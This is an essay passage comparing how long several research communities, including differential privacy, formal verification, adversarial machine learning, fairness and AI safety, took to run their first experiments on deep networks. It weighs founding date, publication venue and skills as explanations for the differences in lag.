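The usual comparison may also be unfair because of which communities it includes. Anyone who wants to show that AI safety was late will naturally compare it with groups known for their early work on neural networks. Suppose that, of 20 communities studying the harms of technology, ten published at machine-learning conferences and ten elsewhere, and that four of the first ten and three of the second took up deep learning early. Someone who picks two early communities from the first group and a late one from the second will see a perfect match between where communities published and whether they started early, although the shares that started early are 40% and 30%.

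Political scientists have argued about a case of this kind. Theda Skocpol linked social revolutions to foreign threats, using countries such as France, Russia and China. Barbara Geddes objected that Skocpol had chosen cases by their outcome. Sekhon accepts that objection but thinks Geddes's own data support a weaker claim, that a foreign threat makes revolution more likely without guaranteeing it. Testing this claim requires comparing how often revolution occurs with and without a threat, so researchers need cases with every combination of the two. Seawright notes that other scholars have disputed the objection about case selection, at least as Geddes and others first made it.

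Another problem is that people can choose where to work based on their outlook, as Nate Soares did when he left Google for MIRI. Workplace could then predict who runs experiments even if moving the same people to Google would not have changed whether they ran them.

### Founding date as a rival cause

A simpler explanation, which involves none of these four causes, is when each community formed. A community that forms after the shift to deep learning in 2012 doesn't have to make that shift, because the people who join it bring current methods. An older community has reviewers, textbooks and half-finished projects that depend on earlier methods.

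The work on adversarial examples in deep networks began with the December 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Because that paper started the field, the field's 14-month lag measures how long it took for someone to notice a flaw in the new networks, rather than how long a community took to change its methods. Fairness researchers held their first workshop in 2014, while the Singularity Institute was founded in 2000. Founding date therefore also puts the three communities in roughly the right order, and is a fifth cause that the comparison can't separate from the other four.

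Communities that already existed in 2012 are a better test, because all of them had to switch to deep learning. If AI safety was unusually slow, it should have been the last or nearly the last of them to switch.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that an analysis reveals very little about any one person in the data. It dates from 2006, and its early papers appeared at conferences on cryptography. The usual version of the guarantee compares two sets of data, d and d′, that differ in a single record:

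P(M(d) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(d′) is in S) + δ

Here M(d) is the result of the analysis, such as a trained model, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If ε = 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so a result with a 1% chance without someone's record has at most about a 7.4% chance with it. Smaller values give more privacy.

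The first experiment on deep networks in this field seems to be in Shokri and Shmatikov's *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, published in October 2015, 36 months after AlexNet. They had a practical reason to study deep learning. Companies were training networks on people's photographs and voice recordings, and hospitals that wanted to train a network together often couldn't legally pool their patients' records. Most earlier work on privacy in machine learning had dealt with simpler methods, such as decision trees and naive Bayes.

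In their system, each participant trains a copy of the network on its own data and shares only some of the resulting changes to the weights. Participants who shared 10% of them reached 99.14% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.17% for a network trained on everyone's data and 93.16% for participants who worked alone. Participants could also make what they shared differentially private by adding random noise.

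In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) thought this guarantee was too weak. Shokri and Shmatikov had calculated the privacy loss for each weight separately. Abadi and colleagues put ε for the whole model at several thousand, which gives no meaningful protection. Even at ε = 8, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by almost 3,000.

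Their own method limits how much each training example can affect the model. The computer works out how a single photograph would change the weights, and shrinks any change longer than a set limit C to length C. If C is 4, a change of length 10 is multiplied by 0.4. The computer then adds up the changes for a group of photographs, adds noise in proportion to C to hide most of the influence each photograph still has, and adjusts the weights.

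Every adjustment uses up some privacy, so the researchers also needed a way to add up the losses over thousands of steps. The best existing formula overestimated the total. For one typical setting with 10,000 steps, it gave ε = 9.34, while a new method gave 1.26. One record could multiply a probability by up to about 11,400 under the first figure, and by up to about 3.5 under the second. With the new method, Abadi and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on digits at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, about 1.3 percentage points below an ordinary network. On small colour photographs, accuracy fell further, from 80% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8.

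This gives a reason for delay that has little to do with what anyone believed about AI. The strong earlier results were for models whose training error has a simple bowl shape, which makes proofs much easier. The training error of deep networks doesn't have that shape, so privacy researchers had to invent new tools before they could offer a useful guarantee. The seven researchers who did so, all working at Google, combined expertise in privacy and deep learning. Ilya Mironov had co-written one of the founding papers on differential privacy in 2006, and Ian Goodfellow had helped discover adversarial examples in deep networks.

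### Four more communities

Formal verification means trying to prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries. It goes back to the 1960s, and one of its main conferences is Computer Aided Verification (CAV). Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella verified a small neural network with one hidden layer in 2010, two years before AlexNet. Deep networks were much harder to verify. In a common design, each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

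In February 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues released Reluplex, a program that avoids most of the combinations by putting off splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. They used it on deep networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. The lag is 52 months if counted to Reluplex, or 48 if counted to an October 2016 preprint by Xiaowei Huang and colleagues on verifying image classifiers.

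Researchers in the older security branch of adversarial machine learning already studied attacks on classifiers, so they had good reason to act quickly. Yet Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and their colleagues seem to have published their first attack on a deep network only in August 2017, after 58 months. They attacked the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognise 28 objects. As Biggio and Roli describe it, small changes to a picture of a laundry detergent made the system classify it as a cup.

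Even then, they changed their methods very little. The robot's deep network only turned each picture into a list of numbers, and support vector machines, which the group had been attacking for years, used those numbers to classify the picture. Other security researchers had moved to deep learning sooner. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues published a defence for deep networks in November 2015, after 37 months, but they hadn't helped build the older branch.

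Discrimination-aware data mining began in 2008 with a paper at KDD, a data-mining conference. The researchers who first trained deep networks for fairness, in November 2015, came from machine learning. The data miners' own lag is therefore at least 37 months and could be much longer.

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines follow moral principles, took shape around a 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Much of its early work used explicit rules and logic, but in 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify moral cases. The earliest clear experiment on a deep network may be from January 2019, when Sophie Jentzsch and colleagues looked for moral judgements in a network trained on text. An earlier one could well exist, so this is the least certain of the dates.

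| Community | Founded | Main venues | First experiment on a deep network | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 2006 | Cryptography and security conferences | October 2015 | 36 |
| Discrimination-aware data mining | 2008 | Data-mining conferences | November 2015 at the earliest | 37 or more |
| Formal verification | 1960s | CAV and similar conferences | October 2016 | 48 |
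| AI safety | 2000 | Web forums and MIRI's reports | June 2017 (paper) | 56 |
| Older security branch | 2004 | Security workshops, some machine-learning conferences | August 2017 | 58 |
| Machine ethics | 2005 | Symposia and philosophy journals | January 2019 at the latest | 75 at the latest |

### Which explanation fits the wider set?

Founding date separates the slower communities from the fastest one. The six older communities each took at least three years to run an experiment on a deep network, while the one that formed around such networks took 14 months. Among those six, however, the older communities weren't consistently slower. If they were, the older community would have the longer lag in most of the 15 possible pairs. On the dates in the table, it does in 8, about what chance would produce.

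Publishing at machine-learning conferences doesn't seem to have mattered much either. Differential privacy researchers mostly published elsewhere, yet they began working on deep networks at almost the same time as fairness researchers, who met at NIPS. The security researchers who had held a workshop at NIPS five years before AlexNet took longer than both groups to do so.

A preference for proof over experiment can't have been enough to keep a community away from deep learning. Researchers in verification and differential privacy want guarantees that hold in every case, as MIRI did, and they looked for guarantees that would cover deep networks. MIRI's more specific belief, that a safe system would need a different design, is harder to test because no other community clearly shared it. Machine ethics comes closest, since many of its members expected programmers to write moral principles down.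 It was also the slowest to take up deep learning, which is weak evidence that such a belief causes delay.

The choice of subject fits the wider set best. A network trained on private photographs can leak them even if its abilities are limited, so privacy researchers had something to study as soon as companies began using deep learning. Verification researchers also had a suitable subject, but needed better tools. Researchers interested in moral judgement needed a network that could handle language, which came years later. AI safety researchers, many of whom needed agents, fall in between. The older security branch is the clear exception, because it studied attacks on classifiers and could have studied them on AlexNet as soon as it appeared.

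Skills matter as well, judging by who wrote the papers. Specialists in neural networks ran the first deep-learning experiments on fairness, and one of them helped with the stronger privacy guarantee. But Shokri and Shmatikov worked on security and privacy at universities, so a community didn't always need to wait for specialists to join.

Three of these first experiments appeared within two months of one another. Shokri and Shmatikov published theirs in October 2015, and the first fairness papers and the defence by Papernot and colleagues followed in November. These researchers had different training, subjects and conferences, so the timing suggests that something they shared had changed. By then, free software had made deep networks much easier to train, and the networks had become common enough in products to be worth studying.

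### How much depends on a few dates

AI safety is fourth of the six communities in the table. If we count the 2016 blog post and treat Reluplex as the first work on verification, it moves up to third. If we count Papernot and colleagues as part of the older security branch, it drops to fifth. It comes last only if someone also finds a much earlier experiment in machine ethics.

The argument against conferences is more fragile, because it depends on including Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 paper. Abadi and colleagues thought its guarantee was too weak, and someone who agrees might measure from their July 2016 paper instead. The lag for differential privacy then rises from 36 months to 45, eight months behind fairness, and the first experiment comes from a Google team that included a deep-learning specialist. That would make differential privacy fit an explanation based on skills and workplace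 very well, instead of being evidence against it. The 2015 paper should count, because the lag measures when a community started experimenting, not when it succeeded.

The founding-date test is no more robust. If the data miners didn't train a deep network until 2019 or later, the older community has the longer lag in only 4 of the 15 pairs. Counting small networks changes even more. Machine ethics moves from last place to first, starting six years before AlexNet, and verification starts two years before AlexNet.

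The communities also overlap more than a table suggests. Cynthia Dwork helped create both differential privacy and the mathematical study of fairness. Goodfellow worked on adversarial examples and then on privacy, and fairness research grew partly out of discrimination-aware data mining. When the same people carry methods from one field to another, two early starts may count as only one case, so the six older communities provide fewer than six independent tests.
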